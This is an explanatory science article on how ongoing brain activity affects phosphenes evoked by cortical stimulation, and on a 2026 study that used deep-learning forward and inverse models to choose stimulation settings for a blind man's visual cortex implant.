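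*Distinct Oscillatory Frequencies Underlie Excitability of Human Occipital and Parietal Cortex* (Samaha, Gosseries and Postle, 2017) confirmed the effect in ten people. The volunteers rated each phosphene on a scale from "clearly absent" (recorded as 0) to "clearly present" (100). The average rating was 42.5 after a pulse and 1.9 on trials without one, so people weren't just imagining phosphenes. Alpha was stronger before pulses that received low ratings. The team also stimulated the parietal cortex, farther forward and higher up, where pulses can produce phosphenes too. There the ratings varied with the faster beta rhythm, at 13 to 20 cycles per second. The rhythm that indicates how responsive the cortex is may therefore differ between areas.

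Phosphenes tended to be more common when alpha was weaker, but the difference was small. Fakche and colleagues sorted the trials of nine people into three equal groups by alpha strength. The volunteers saw phosphenes on 48% of trials with weak alpha, 46% with medium alpha and 44% with strong alpha. This trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

The direction of the relationship between alpha and the response may also depend on the strength of the pulse. Pulses to the motor cortex make muscles twitch. *Interactions of transcranial magnetic stimulation with brain oscillations*, a 2024 review, reports that strong alpha there went with smaller twitches when pulses were near the threshold, as the phosphene results would suggest, but with larger twitches when pulses were clearly stronger. If the visual cortex behaves in the same way, an implant using a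 rule it learned near the threshold could adjust in the wrong direction at higher currents.

It is also unclear which part of the response alpha affects. *Probing dynamical cortical gating of attention with concurrent TMS-EEG* (2020) measured the response of the early visual cortex about 20 milliseconds after a pulse. The response changed with where the person directed their attention but was unrelated to alpha activity before the pulse. Alpha may have more influence on how activity spreads afterwards than on how many neurons fire at first, although this experiment did not measure phosphenes.

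### The timing of the pulse within the alpha cycle

Dugué and colleagues (2011), in *The Phase of Ongoing Oscillations Mediates the Causal Relation between Brain Excitation*, tested the effect of phase in the same nine people whose data Fakche's team later reanalysed. Each person had 800 trials, 90% with a single pulse and 10% with two pulses 40 milliseconds apart. Participants reported phosphenes on 46% of the single-pulse trials and 92% of the double-pulse trials, which suggests that they were reporting something real. The phase of alpha during the 400 milliseconds before the pulse differed between trials with and without a phosphene. The chance of a phosphene changed by about 15% between the best phase and the opposite one.

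Samaha and colleagues found a similar effect in their ten volunteers, whose ratings varied by about 11% over the alpha cycle. They found no such effect for the parietal cortex. Fakche's reanalysis showed that phase mattered more when alpha was strong, as the theory of pulsed inhibition predicts. The reanalysis used Dugué's data, so it does not independently confirm the phase effect.

In these experiments, the pulses arrived at random points in the cycle, and the researchers sorted the trials afterwards. *Sounds Reset Rhythms of Visual Cortex and Corresponding Human Visual Perception* (2012) describes an experiment in which the researchers controlled the timing. They played a short sound, which they expected to restart the alpha cycle, and delivered a magnetic pulse 30 to 300 milliseconds later. Phosphenes were most common 75 to 120 milliseconds after the sound and again after 180 to 225 milliseconds.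 The midpoints of those windows are 105 milliseconds apart, close to the length of one alpha cycle. Because the researchers chose the delays, the pattern can't be a by-product of when people happened to be alert. It is also hard to see why any other effect of the sound on the visual cortex would produce two peaks at that spacing.

Experiments with faint images have given less consistent results. In *Perception of near-threshold visual stimuli is influenced by prestimulus alpha-band amplitude*, Melcón, Stern and colleagues (2024) asked students to detect faint striped patches in three tasks, with usable recordings from 28 to 31 people in each. Alpha strength predicted whether people saw the patches, but only when it fluctuated spontaneously. Phase had no detectable influence, even on trials with strong alpha, and a Bayesian analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect. Melcón and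 colleagues also list several earlier failures to find a phase effect, two of them in preregistered studies, where the plans were set in advance.

The phosphene experiments on their list were all successes. That may be because a magnetic pulse acts on the cortex at a precise moment, whereas the signal from an image must first pass through the eye and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. But the two independent phosphene datasets, Dugué's and Samaha's, cover only 19 people, and small studies can easily produce false positives. Ruzzoli, Torralba Cuello and colleagues (2023), in *An EEGManyLabs study to test the role of the alpha phase*, set out plans for many laboratories to repeat one of the original experiments with images. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* adds new evidence that alpha phase affects the perception of images.

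### How much alpha can predict

Even if the phase effect is real, it is small. Fakche and colleagues write that phase explained about 15% of the variability in phosphene perception, but this figure is the gap between the best and worst phases. The share of variance explained, in the usual statistical sense, is far lower. Suppose that the chance of a phosphene rises and falls smoothly over the cycle by 15 percentage points, 7.5 on either side of the 46% average. Dividing the variance that this produces by the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome gives

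(0.075² / 2) / (0.46 × 0.54) ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. Someone who guessed "no phosphene" every time would be right on 54% of trials, and knowing the phase would raise that to about 55.5%. The differences in alpha strength in the same nine people explain even less, about a tenth of one percent.

These effects would correspond to small shifts in the threshold. With the 5 μA spread from the invented example, a difference of 15 percentage points near the middle of the curve would require a shift of 3 μA, and the difference between weak and strong alpha would require a shift of about 1 μA. The thresholds in the example moved by 20 μA. If real thresholds move that far, alpha measured on the scalp reveals very little of the movement.

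The experiments may underestimate the influence of brain state. An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of a large area, and the few millimetres that matter may be in a different state from the average. The design also hides slow changes. Whenever a volunteer saw phosphenes on more than 75% or fewer than 25% of the last 20 trials, Dugué's team paused and adjusted the pulse strength to cancel out the effects of practice, tiredness and changes in alertness. An implant would have to cope with these effects. Recordings from individual neurons might capture both the local and the slower changes.

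### Neurons recorded before electrical stimulation

*Prestimulation neuronal activity predicts visual awareness of phosphene elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings from a sighted man who had electrodes in his brain for medical reasons. One electrode lay in V1 and had fine wires at its tip that could record individual neurons. The team first flashed images to find the neurons' receptive fields, which were about 17 degrees to the left of centre. They then raised the current between two larger contacts on the same electrode until the patient saw a phosphene, which appeared close to those receptive fields.

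The patient first saw a phosphene at 1.4 milliamps, and the team took 1.3 milliamps as the threshold. They then stimulated at that current ten times, for five seconds each, with 40 pulses per second. The patient saw a phosphene on seven of the ten trials. He never reported one on sham trials.

Two to three seconds before stimulation, the seven neurons that the team recorded fired more if the patient was about to see a phosphene. This fits the simple idea that a more active cortex is closer to responding. Eight to ten seconds before stimulation, however, they fired more before failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that slow drifts in spontaneous activity change what people perceive. The alpha rhythm did not differ, but before successful trials the slower theta rhythm was stronger in the earlier period and the faster gamma rhythm was weaker in the later one.

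This is the most direct evidence that the state of human V1 affects electrically produced phosphenes, but ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion. The statistical tests treat the seven neurons as separate pieces of evidence, although neurons that close together tend to raise and lower their firing together. It is safer to count trials. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten trials fail, so firing would be higher on all three failures than on all seven successes by chance in one experiment in 120. The reverse pattern would be just as likely. If the team compared each of the ten seconds before stimulation, at least one perfect split in either direction could occur by chance in as many as one experiment in six.

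The paper's results also contain inconsistencies. For the eighth second before stimulation, the paper gives a p-value of 0.033, but the test statistic corresponds to 0.063, which is not significant. For the tenth second, the sign of the test statistic suggests more firing before successes, but the text describes the opposite. The reversal between the early and late periods is therefore less certain than the difference just before stimulation.

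Some of the activity before a trial could also have been left over from the previous one, unless the team waited a long time between trials. After a successful trial, the neurons were still firing at a higher rate 11 to 29 seconds after stimulation began.

### Adding to the response or changing its size

Ongoing activity could affect the response in two ways. It might simply add to it:

total activity = ongoing activity + effect of the pulse

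Or it might change how strongly the cortex responds:

total activity = ongoing activity + gain × effect of the pulse

If a pulse always adds the same amount of activity, a computer could predict the total by adding the ongoing activity to an average response. The threshold would still drift if a phosphene required that total to reach a certain level. If the amount added depends on the brain's state, the computer has to learn how each state changes the effect of each pulse. The pulsed inhibition theory describes this second case. *State-Dependent Brain Stimulation for Visual Neurorehabilitation*, a 2025 review, takes the same general approach, treating the effects of stimulation as an interaction between ongoing activity and the stimulation settings.

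Studies of ordinary vision provide evidence that ongoing activity simply adds to the brain's response to a stimulus. In the best-known, a 1996 animal study, Arieli and colleagues argued that ongoing activity accounts for much of the variation in the cortex's responses. Melcón and colleagues cite it for the view that perception depends on both the stimulus and the current state of the brain. *The influence of spontaneous activity on stimulus processing in primary visual cortex* reports a similar result from brain scans of people. The researchers estimated spontaneous activity in the part of V1 that responded to an image by using other parts of V1 whose activity matched it at rest. Spontaneous changes caused a large share of the variation in both the brain's responses and the volunteers' behaviour, but showed little sign of altering the effect of the image itself.

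Much of this variation seems to arise in the cortex. *Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* compares neurons in V4, a later area of the visual cortex, with neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges many signals with the cortex. Responses varied significantly less in the pulvinar. The paper also cites earlier evidence that responses in the visual cortex vary most when its neurons are synchronised, meaning that the activity of many of them rises and falls together.

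The results with electrical pulses are mixed. Huang and colleagues showed their two patients an image 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds after each pulse. They measured high-frequency activity, which roughly follows the firing rate of nearby neurons, and the evoked potential, a voltage wave that reflects inputs arriving at many neurons at once. In the high-frequency activity, the responses to the pulse and the image simply added together. But the evoked potential produced by the image was larger when the pulse and image were closer together in time, so the pulse had changed the response. The experiment tested how a pulse affects the response to an image, and ongoing activity might not affect the response to a pulse in the same way. But the results suggest that addition alone doesn't fully explain how responses combine, and that whether they add can depend on what the electrodes measure.

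### From sighted volunteers to blind implant users

All the human experiments above involved sighted people, and the volunteers in the magnetic studies were unusually responsive to stimulation. Of the 30 people recruited for *Mapping the visual brain areas susceptible to phosphene induction through brain stimulation*, only 12 saw phosphenes reliably, and nine saw none after single pulses. Samaha's team kept 10 of 17 recruits and Dugué's analysed 9 of 17, partly because some recruits did not see phosphenes reliably. Responsiveness in people like these may also fluctuate more or less than in others. Wang's and Huang's patients had electrodes in place because of brain disease. Epileptic activity can contaminate recordings from such patients, and seizures can change the cortex, according to the 2026 review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*.

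Magnetic pulses also act on a much larger area than electrical ones. The coils in these studies were 70 mm across and acted through the skull, while the needles of a Utah array are 0.4 mm apart. A magnetic pulse affects many small patches of cortex at once, some responsive and some not, which would tend to even out the differences between trials. A single electrode acts on one patch, so its effect may depend more on that patch's state.

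A magnetic pulse lasts well under a millisecond, so it arrives at a definite point in the alpha cycle. The trains in the Spanish study lasted 166 milliseconds, or about 1.7 cycles, so each one included both good and bad phases wherever it began. Phase is therefore unlikely to explain why one train worked and another did not, unless the first few pulses decide the outcome. Alpha strength and slower changes in firing are more likely explanations because they last longer than a train.

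Alpha rhythms are also different in blind people, so researchers would have to check that weak alpha indicates a responsive cortex in each user before using it to guide an implant. An array inside the cortex can also record other signals, including the firing of individual neurons, which may predict the response even if alpha doesn't.

A correlation between earlier activity and a phosphene does not show that the activity caused it. The 2026 review points out that arousal, attention and expectation can all differ before a person sees something. An alert volunteer might have weaker alpha and also be readier to report a faint phosphene, even if their visual cortex is no more responsive. This matters more if an implant raises the current to compensate than if it only needs to predict what will happen, because extra current can't correct for a change in someone's willingness to say "yes". *From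 Oscillations to Brain States*, a September 2026 review, describes equipment that detects a chosen phase as it happens and delivers a magnetic pulse at that moment. This is a harder test than sorting trials afterwards, because the equipment has to identify the brain state in time to use it, as an implant would.

What a blind person is thinking about may change the state of the cortex. In *Beyond Sight*, Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues (2024) recorded from a blind person with a 96-electrode array in V1. They stimulated one of three electrodes and asked the participant to remember the phosphene for three to five seconds, then to picture it in as much detail as possible when a sound played. Activity in V1 differed from its spontaneous level throughout. A computer program trained on activity from the picturing periods correctly identified which electrode the team had used in 97% of the remembering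 periods, while guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

The team used the same electrode for ten trials in a row, so slow drift in the recordings may have made the computer's task easier. But if remembering a phosphene does change V1 activity, each percept could affect the response to the next pulse. In the ten-burst test, the woman had only two seconds between bursts. After she saw a phosphene on the seventh burst, remembering it could have put her cortex in a different state for the eighth.

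## How the 2026 study chose its stimulation

The alpha rhythm explains too little of the variation for an implant to choose its settings well from alpha alone. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* describes a different approach using a neural network, a computer program with many adjustable numbers that researchers tune on examples. The team recorded how one man's cortex responded to thousands of stimulation patterns and trained a network to predict the responses. They then worked backwards from a desired response to the settings that should produce it.

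### The participant and the data

The participant was a 27-year-old man who had gone blind after a traumatic brain injury. In 2024, surgeons at Hospital IMED Elche in Spain implanted a 96-channel Utah array in his visual cortex, to stay for six months. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) describes the study as part of a broader feasibility trial. The study's lead authors were Pehuén Moure of ETH Zurich, Jacob Granley of UC Santa Barbara, and Fabrizio Grani of Miguel Hernández University. Granley had led the 2024 study of remembered phosphenes, and Grani had led the 2025 study of neural activity and phosphene perception. The experiments took place in Eduardo Fernández's laboratory at Miguel Hernández University, according to UCSB.

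DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the team recorded responses to 5,818 random stimulations and 484 structured ones that used several electrodes, for a total of 6,302. The recordings took place on 26 days spread over about four months. Michael Beyeler, who supervised the work at UC Santa Barbara, also puts the total at more than 6,000 in a series of posts about the preprint (Beyeler, 2025).

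There are two good reasons to stimulate at random. The first is that random patterns spread the trials over many combinations of electrodes. The array has 4,560 possible pairs of electrodes, and testing each pair separately even twice would take more trials than the team had. But a pattern of ten electrodes contains 45 pairs. If every random pattern used ten, each pair would appear about 57 times, each time with different other electrodes, and a computer could estimate the pair's effect from what those trials had in common.

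The other reason is that random settings are unrelated to the brain state. If the experimenters had instead raised the current whenever the man seemed drowsy, high currents would have coincided with an unresponsive cortex in the data, and a network could have learned that high currents have weak effects.

The network learned from the recordings, not from the man's reports of what he saw. He reported whether he saw a phosphene, and in some experiments he described its shape, size, brightness and colour, but the team used these reports to study perception. This keeps changes in his judgement out of the training. It also means that the network can only learn to control neural activity, so researchers still have to work out which activity produces which percept.

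### The forward model

Engineers call a network like this a forward model, because it goes in the same direction as the cortex does, from stimulation to response:

predicted response = f(u, x)

Here u stands for the stimulation settings, x for the brain state, and f for the network's calculation. DeepTech describes the inputs as the choice of electrodes, the current on each one and the state of the brain before stimulation. The network predicts how the population of neurons around the array will respond.

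The preprint of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* specifies that the network predicts the response on a single trial. Neuroscientists often average the responses to many repetitions of the same stimulus, which removes much of the noise and makes responses far easier to predict. But averaging also removes the differences between brain states, and an implant user sees the result of each pulse train separately.

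Training begins with arbitrary parameters, so the first predictions are useless. The computer compares each prediction with the response that the electrodes recorded, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole data set. A common measure of the error is the average squared difference:

error = average of (recorded response − f(u, x))²

A network that minimises this loss learns the average response for each combination of settings and brain state. Without the brain state x as an input, it can only learn the average over all brain states, and the state's effect looks like noise.

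A much simpler model could also take the brain state as an input. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It would have 192 inputs, one current and one measure of ongoing activity for each of the 96 electrodes, and would need 18,528 parameters to predict the response at all of them. DeepTech reports that the team's network has about 1.2 million parameters, about 65 times as many.

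The linear model is too limited because it only adds up the separate effects of the brain state and each electrode's current. It predicts that an extra 10 μA on one electrode will have the same effect however responsive the cortex is, and whether or not the neighbouring electrodes are on. The abstract describes the responses as nonlinear and dependent on state, so the model has to allow the current's effect to vary with the brain state and electrodes to strengthen or weaken each other's effects. A neural network can learn both kinds of interaction without anyone specifying them first.

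If each stimulation yielded one number per electrode, the team would have recorded about 605,000 values, half as many as the network has parameters. A network this large and flexible could memorise its training examples, including their noise, and then fail on new ones. The usual safeguard is to keep some trials out of training and measure the error on those.

If researchers pick the test trials at random, most will come from the same days as trials in the training set, and the network can do well by learning the peculiarities of those days. Leaving out whole days is a harder test because the cortex will have changed since the network's last training example. An implant in daily use has to work under these harder conditions.

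### What the brain state adds to the prediction

According to Beyeler, including brain activity from before stimulation in the forward model "drastically improved predictions across sessions" and made the model robust to changes from day to day.

This supports the idea that the state of the cortex matters, but it doesn't show how quickly the relevant part of the state changes. If the cortex responds strongly on Monday and weakly on Thursday, and resting activity also differs between the two days, a network could use the resting activity just to tell which kind of day it is. Its predictions across sessions would improve a great deal, even if resting activity couldn't explain why two trials four seconds apart on Monday had different results.

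Shuffling the measurements of brain state among each day's trials could separate the effects of slow drift from those of faster changes. The network would still get measurements from the right day, but from the wrong trial. If its predictions stayed just as good, the benefit would come from tracking slow drift, and a single measurement each morning would be enough. If they got worse, at least part of the benefit would come from tracking faster changes, like those that may explain the ten-burst test.

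Fast changes are also harder to measure. A neuron that fires at random, ten times a second on average, averages one spike per tenth of a second, but in more than a third of those windows it doesn't fire at all. One neuron therefore reveals very little about the state of the cortex in that time. Measuring for a full second would give about ten spikes, but a state that lasts half a second would be over before the measurement was. Recording from many electrodes helps. Thirty such neurons produce about 30 spikes in a tenth of a second, give or take five or six, so a moderate change in their shared activity begins to stand out.

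### An example with one electrode

A single electrode with invented numbers shows how a forward model can be used to choose a current. Suppose that

response = gain × 0.5 × current

where the current is in microamps, the response is in arbitrary units, and the gain depends on the brain state. The target is a response of 20. When the gain is 1.0, the right current is 20 / 0.5 = 40 μA. When the gain falls to 0.8, each microamp produces only 0.4 units, so the right current is 20 / 0.4 = 50 μA. An open-loop implant that always delivers 40 μA gets a response of 16 in the weaker state.

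A model without the brain state would do slightly better than that. If both states are equally common, it learns the average effect of 0.45 units per microamp and chooses 44.4 μA. The response is then too strong in one state and too weak in the other:

| How the implant sets the current | Current and response at gain 1.0 | Current and response at gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 μA | 40 μA gives 20 | 40 μA gives 16 |
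| From the average of both states | 44.4 μA gives 22.2 | 44.4 μA gives 17.8 |
| From the measured state | 40 μA gives 20 | 50 μA gives 20 |

The adjustment is only as good as the measurement. If the implant calculates the current from a measured gain, but the actual gain is different when the pulses arrive, then

response = target × actual gain / measured gain

If an implant measures a gain of 0.8 and delivers 50 μA, but the gain has meanwhile returned to 1.0, the response will be 25. A fixed 40 μA would have been right at that moment. Raising the current also can't compensate for every drop in gain. At a gain of 0.3, the right current would be 133 μA, which is above the 128 μA maximum that Fernández and colleagues set in the earlier participant.

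In this example, division gives the answer. The real forward model takes up to 96 currents as input and has about 1.2 million parameters, and no formula inverts it. The team instead used two methods, a gradient-based optimizer and an inverse network.

### The gradient-based optimizer

The optimizer begins with some set of currents and uses the forward model to predict the response. It then changes the currents a little to bring the prediction closer to the target, and repeats this until further changes no longer help. If r* is the target, it looks for the settings u that minimise

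J(u) = |f(u, x) − r*|²

where the bars mean that the squared differences at all the recording sites are added together. The network's parameters stay as they were after training, and so does the measured brain state x. Only the settings change. The whole search takes place inside the computer, so the man received no pulses until it was over.

The gradient is the slope of J. For each electrode, it gives which way to change the current and how strongly J will respond. In the one-electrode example with a gain of 1.0, J is (0.5 × current − 20)², and its slope is 0.5 × current − 20. A simple search subtracts the slope from the current at each step. From 20 μA, where the slope is −10, it moves to 30 μA. There the slope is −5, so it moves to 35, then to 37.5, approaching 40. With a gain of 0.8, the same procedure ends at 50 μA.

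The computer finds the slopes for all 96 electrodes together by working backwards through the network's calculations once. This is much quicker than changing one current at a time and running the model again after each change. Neural networks learn by the same method, except that training changes the network's parameters, while the optimizer changes the input currents.

DeepTech reports that this method was the more precise of the two but took about 10 to 20 seconds per target. A camera running at 30 pictures a second would take 300 to 600 pictures in that time.

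A search like this can stop at settings where every small change makes the prediction worse, even though a completely different pattern would be better. Repeating the search from several different starting patterns reduces this risk but takes longer.

The optimizer can also find settings that work only in the model. The forward model is most reliable for patterns similar to those in its training data and may be badly wrong about others. Because the optimizer tries a great many patterns and keeps the one with the best prediction, it may choose a pattern whose prediction is excellent only because the model is wrong. A forward model that does well on recorded trials could therefore still be a poor guide to new stimulation. To test this, the team delivered the patterns to the same man and recorded what happened.

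### The inverse network

The second method moves the slow work to an earlier stage. The team trained another neural network to take a wanted response and produce the settings directly:

u = h(r*, x)

According to the preprint, both methods adapted the settings to the resting activity, so x appears here as well. The network takes time to train, but this only has to be done once. DeepTech reports that the trained network produces a pattern in about 50 microseconds, 200,000 to 400,000 times as fast as the optimizer. A single phase of one pulse in the earlier Spanish study lasted more than three times as long as that.

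The inverse network was slightly less accurate than the optimizer because it has to handle every target and every brain state with one set of parameters, while the optimizer works on one target at a time and can keep improving its answer. An implant could use the network's answer as the starting point for a short search by the optimizer.

An inverse network can be trained in two ways. The more obvious is to reverse the recorded data, using each response as the input and the settings that produced it as the target output. This can fail when several patterns produce the same response. Suppose two electrodes lie on either side of a group of neurons, and 40 μA on either one produces the wanted response, but currents below 30 μA have no effect. If half the examples used the left electrode and half the right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will output the average, 20 μA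 on both, which has no effect.

The other way to train the inverse network is to connect it to the forward model. The inverse network outputs settings, the forward model predicts the response to them, and training reduces the difference between the predicted response and the target. The network can then learn to use either the left electrode or the right, because either one gives a predicted response close to the target and their average does not. Beyeler describes both methods as ways of inverting the forward model, which fits this second arrangement better. Errors in the forward model would affect an inverse network trained this way, as they affect the optimizer.

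### Targets with many solutions or none

The array has so many electrodes that different patterns can often produce the same response. In another invented example, two electrodes, A and B, each affect the neurons at two recording sites:

response at site 1 = 0.5 × A + 0.4 × B

response at site 2 = 0.4 × A + 0.5 × B

If only site 1 matters and the target there is 20, then 40 μA on A alone will reach it, and so will 50 μA on B alone or any number of mixtures. With dozens of electrodes there is even more choice. An engineer can use that freedom to save current, for instance by adding a penalty to J that grows with the total:

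J(u) = |f(u, x) − r*|² + λ × total current

A larger λ makes the optimizer accept a slightly worse match in return for less current.

A good model may save current even without a penalty. Suppose the target is 18 at both sites. In the simplest form of the conventional approach, which Beyeler calls "1-to-1 mapping", each electrode is assigned one site, and its current comes from testing that electrode alone. These tests give 36 μA for A at site 1 and the same for B at site 2. But when both deliver 36 μA, each electrode also affects the other's site, and the response at each site is 32.4 instead of 18. A model that includes the overlap gives 20 μA for each electrode, which hits the target exactly with a little over half the current.

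Some targets have no solution. If the target is 18 at site 1 and 0 at site 2, the two equations require 100 μA on A and −80 μA on B. The current on an electrode can't be negative, so no allowed setting produces this response. The closest match, in squared error, is about 22 μA on A alone, which gives 11 at site 1 and nearly 9 at site 2. Neither figure is close to the target, but an optimizer would still return these settings because they are the best available, so its user has to check how large the remaining error is.

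Real cortex has the same limitation on a larger scale. With 96 recording sites, a response is a list of up to 96 numbers, but neighbouring neurons share inputs and influence each other, so most possible lists never occur. Those that do occur lie on a low-dimensional manifold, roughly as the points on a sheet of paper form a thin surface within a room. According to the abstract, the responses that stimulation could produce lay on the manifold of the cortex's own activity. Beyeler adds that control got worse the farther a target was from that manifold.

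The choice of targets therefore affects how successful a method looks. If researchers take a target from a recording, they know that at least one pattern has produced it, though possibly in a different brain state, whereas a target they invent may be impossible to produce. Beyeler's posts describe attempts to produce "new, arbitrary activity patterns" as a further and harder step.

An implant in daily use would need target responses that correspond to what the person should see. The forward model can't supply them because it predicts neural activity, not percepts. A second model would have to convert a desired phosphene into a target response, and researchers could train it only on what the person reports. UC Santa Barbara describes this conversion as a separate part of the problem.

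### What "closed loop" means in this study

UC Santa Barbara says that the team used deep learning to close the loop. The study meets the usual definition of a closed loop because the settings depended on recorded brain activity. The array recorded resting activity, the computer chose settings for that brain state, and the array delivered them and recorded the response. Parolari (2026) writes in *Un joven de 27 años perdió la vista y recibió un implante* that the array recorded the resting activity immediately before each stimulus, while UC Santa Barbara says it did so immediately before each test.

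UC Santa Barbara and DeepTech do not specify whether the team calculated a new pattern for each trial or used one pattern for a series of trials, so the settings may not have changed before every pulse train. The two methods also differ in how recent a measurement they can use. A search that takes 10 seconds can't use a measurement from the last 10 seconds, unless the team runs it in advance for several typical brain states and then uses the result for the state closest to the measured one. The inverse network could use a measurement that ended a fraction of a millisecond before the first pulse.

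Old measurements can do harm as well as losing their value. Suppose that the gain varies around its average with variance σ², and that its values at the time of measurement and the time of stimulation have a correlation of ρ. For small changes, an implant that corrects fully for the measured gain leaves an error with variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

while an implant that makes no correction leaves σ². Full correction therefore helps only if ρ is above one half. A more cautious implant could correct for a fraction ρ of the measured change, which leaves σ²(1 − ρ²) and never makes matters worse. If ρ is 0.3, full correction increases the variance by 40%, and the cautious correction reduces it by 9%. A network learns the right amount of caution from its training data, but only if the delay in training matches the delay in use.

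A delay of 20 seconds makes no difference for changes from one day to the next, so the optimizer could correct for them as well as the inverse network could. Alpha strength changes much faster, so the optimizer would always be too late to correct for it.

The loop is also closer to what engineers call feedforward control than to feedback. A thermostat uses feedback because it measures a room's temperature and keeps heating until it is right. A boiler with an outdoor thermometer uses feedforward. It burns more fuel on cold days, following a rule about how much heat the house needs, but it doesn't measure the temperature indoors, so if someone leaves a window open, the house stays cold.

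The same could happen in the cortex. In the one-electrode example, suppose scar tissue reduces the effect of each microamp from 0.5 to 0.45 units without changing the resting activity. The implant measures a gain of 1.0, delivers 40 μA and gets a response of 18 instead of 20 on every trial. To correct this, it would have to compare the response with the target and raise the next current to 44.4 μA. The array in Elche recorded the responses, and the team used them to train the forward model, to judge how well each pattern had worked and to study what the man saw. But neither UC Santa Barbara nor DeepTech describes using the error on one trial to adjust the next.

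The 2026 study also does not describe any correction during a pulse train. The inverse network would be fast enough, since its calculation takes less than a sixtieth of the time between pulses at 300 per second. Measurement is the greater difficulty, because continuous feedback would require removing the pulses' interference from the recordings before the next pulse. Such feedback would also need a forward model of how the response develops within the train.

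## What the 2026 study found

When the team delivered the computed patterns to the man in Elche, both methods brought his neural activity closer to the targets than conventional calibration did. The two methods also needed less current and gave him more consistent phosphenes, according to the abstract of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*. Neither that abstract nor the preprint's gives the size of these gains or the number of trials used to measure them. Beyeler calls the work the first data-driven control of neural activity through a visual cortical implant in a blind person.

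### Reaching the targets

In the posts about the preprint, Beyeler writes that both methods shaped the man's neural responses "far better" than 1-to-1 mapping. UCSB refers to conventional approaches in the plural, so 1-to-1 mapping may not have been the only comparison. The optimizer came slightly closer to the targets than the inverse network, according to DeepTech.

Good predictions did not guarantee this result. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) discusses neural networks that accurately predict how visual neurons respond to natural images. Some of these networks are far better than others at designing new images to control the neurons. The Spanish array delivers current instead of images, but the same problem could arise.

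It is hard to judge how large the improvement was. The preprint describes it as significant, which in statistics means that chance alone would rarely produce it. With enough trials, even a small improvement is significant. Suppose that the team had run 400 trials with each method, and that the error varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s. The difference between the two average errors would then have a standard error of

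s × √(2/400) ≈ 0.07s

and an improvement of about 0.14s, a seventh of the ordinary variation between trials, would be enough. Beyeler's "far better" suggests something bigger.

A percentage would also need some interpretation, because no choice of settings can remove all of the error. For one recording site,

average squared error = (average response − target)² + variance between trials

Suppose the target is 20, 1-to-1 mapping gives 24 on average, and the response varies between trials with a standard deviation of 5. The average squared error is 4² + 5² = 41. A method that gets the average exactly right still has an error of 25, which is only 39% lower. If the standard deviation were 2, the same method would reduce the error from 20 to 4, or by 80%.

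A better combination of electrodes mainly corrects the error in the average. Adjusting the settings to the brain state can also reduce the variance between trials, because some of it comes from changes in that state. If the team's methods reduced that variance, that would be direct evidence that they had corrected for some of the cortex's inconsistency.

### Lower currents

Accounting for the overlap between electrodes saves current, because 1-to-1 mapping tends to stimulate the same neurons twice. But the phrase "lower stimulation currents" in the published abstract could refer to the total current or to the current on each electrode. Four electrodes at 40 μA deliver less current in total than ten at 20 μA (160 μA versus 200 μA), but twice as much on each electrode. The total has more to do with how much cortex becomes active, while the current on each electrode has more to do with the strain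 on the tissue at its tip.

The simplest way to make phosphenes reliable is to raise the current until it exceeds the threshold in every brain state. If the new methods used less current in the same trials that produced more consistent phosphenes, they must have improved consistency in some other way.

They might have used more electrodes at a time. In the earlier Spanish participant, stimulating four neighbouring electrodes together lowered the threshold current for each one, although the total current increased. A pattern with many electrodes could therefore be well above threshold with a low current on each.

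### More consistent phosphenes

This result bears most directly on whether an implant can produce the same phosphene twice, but the university's articles leave it out. *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain* (Herrick, 2026) and the two departmental accounts report the better control, the lower currents and the prediction of percepts. DeepTech, however, mentions that perception became more stable.

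The preprint and the published abstract describe the improvement in perception differently. In the preprint, the methods adapted the settings to resting activity, "reliably evoking more stable percepts," which links the stability to the adaptation. In the published abstract, the methods "elicit more consistent perception", which is the last item in a list of their advantages and has no stated cause. The change may be only editorial, but the published wording would still be accurate if the whole gain came from better combinations of electrodes and none from measuring the brain state.

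"Stable" usually describes something that lasts, while "consistent" could describe ten trials within a minute. Neither abstract defines its term or gives the interval between repeats. If the repeats were seconds apart, the result would address the kind of variation seen in the ten-burst test. If they were days apart, it might show only that the method had corrected for slow drift, and both Beyeler and UC Santa Barbara emphasise day-to-day changes.

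The measure of consistency makes a difference too. One candidate is the chance that two trials with the same target agree, so that the man sees a phosphene on both or on neither. If he sees one with probability p on each trial, independently, the chance of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a pattern produces a visible phosphene with probability p, two trials give the same result 50% of the time when p is 50%, and 82% of the time when p is either 90% or 10%. A pattern that almost never works would therefore count as very consistent. A useful measure has to rise with how often phosphenes appear, as well as with agreement between trials.

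Size and brightness have a similar problem. If the man's brightness ratings average 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, a weaker current that halves every rating would lower the average to 4 and the standard deviation to 1. The phosphenes would then look twice as consistent, but they would vary just as much relative to their average. Because the new methods used less current, a fair comparison would have to allow for any dimming.

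There is also a way for better patterns to improve consistency without any information about the brain state. If a pattern spreads its effect over several patches of cortex, and the patches don't all become more or less responsive together, some of the changes cancel out. For n patches that contribute equally, the variation in the total is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where s is the variation in one patch and ρ is the correlation between patches. Four patches that each vary by 20% give a total that varies by 10% if they are independent, 16% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they move in perfect unison. Fernández and colleagues drove four electrodes together in their threshold tests for much the same reason.

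A comparison of three conditions could separate the two explanations:

| Where the settings come from | Allows for overlap between electrodes | Uses the current brain state |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests of each electrode | No | No |
| Forward model with average resting activity | Yes | No |
| Forward model with measured resting activity | Yes | Yes |

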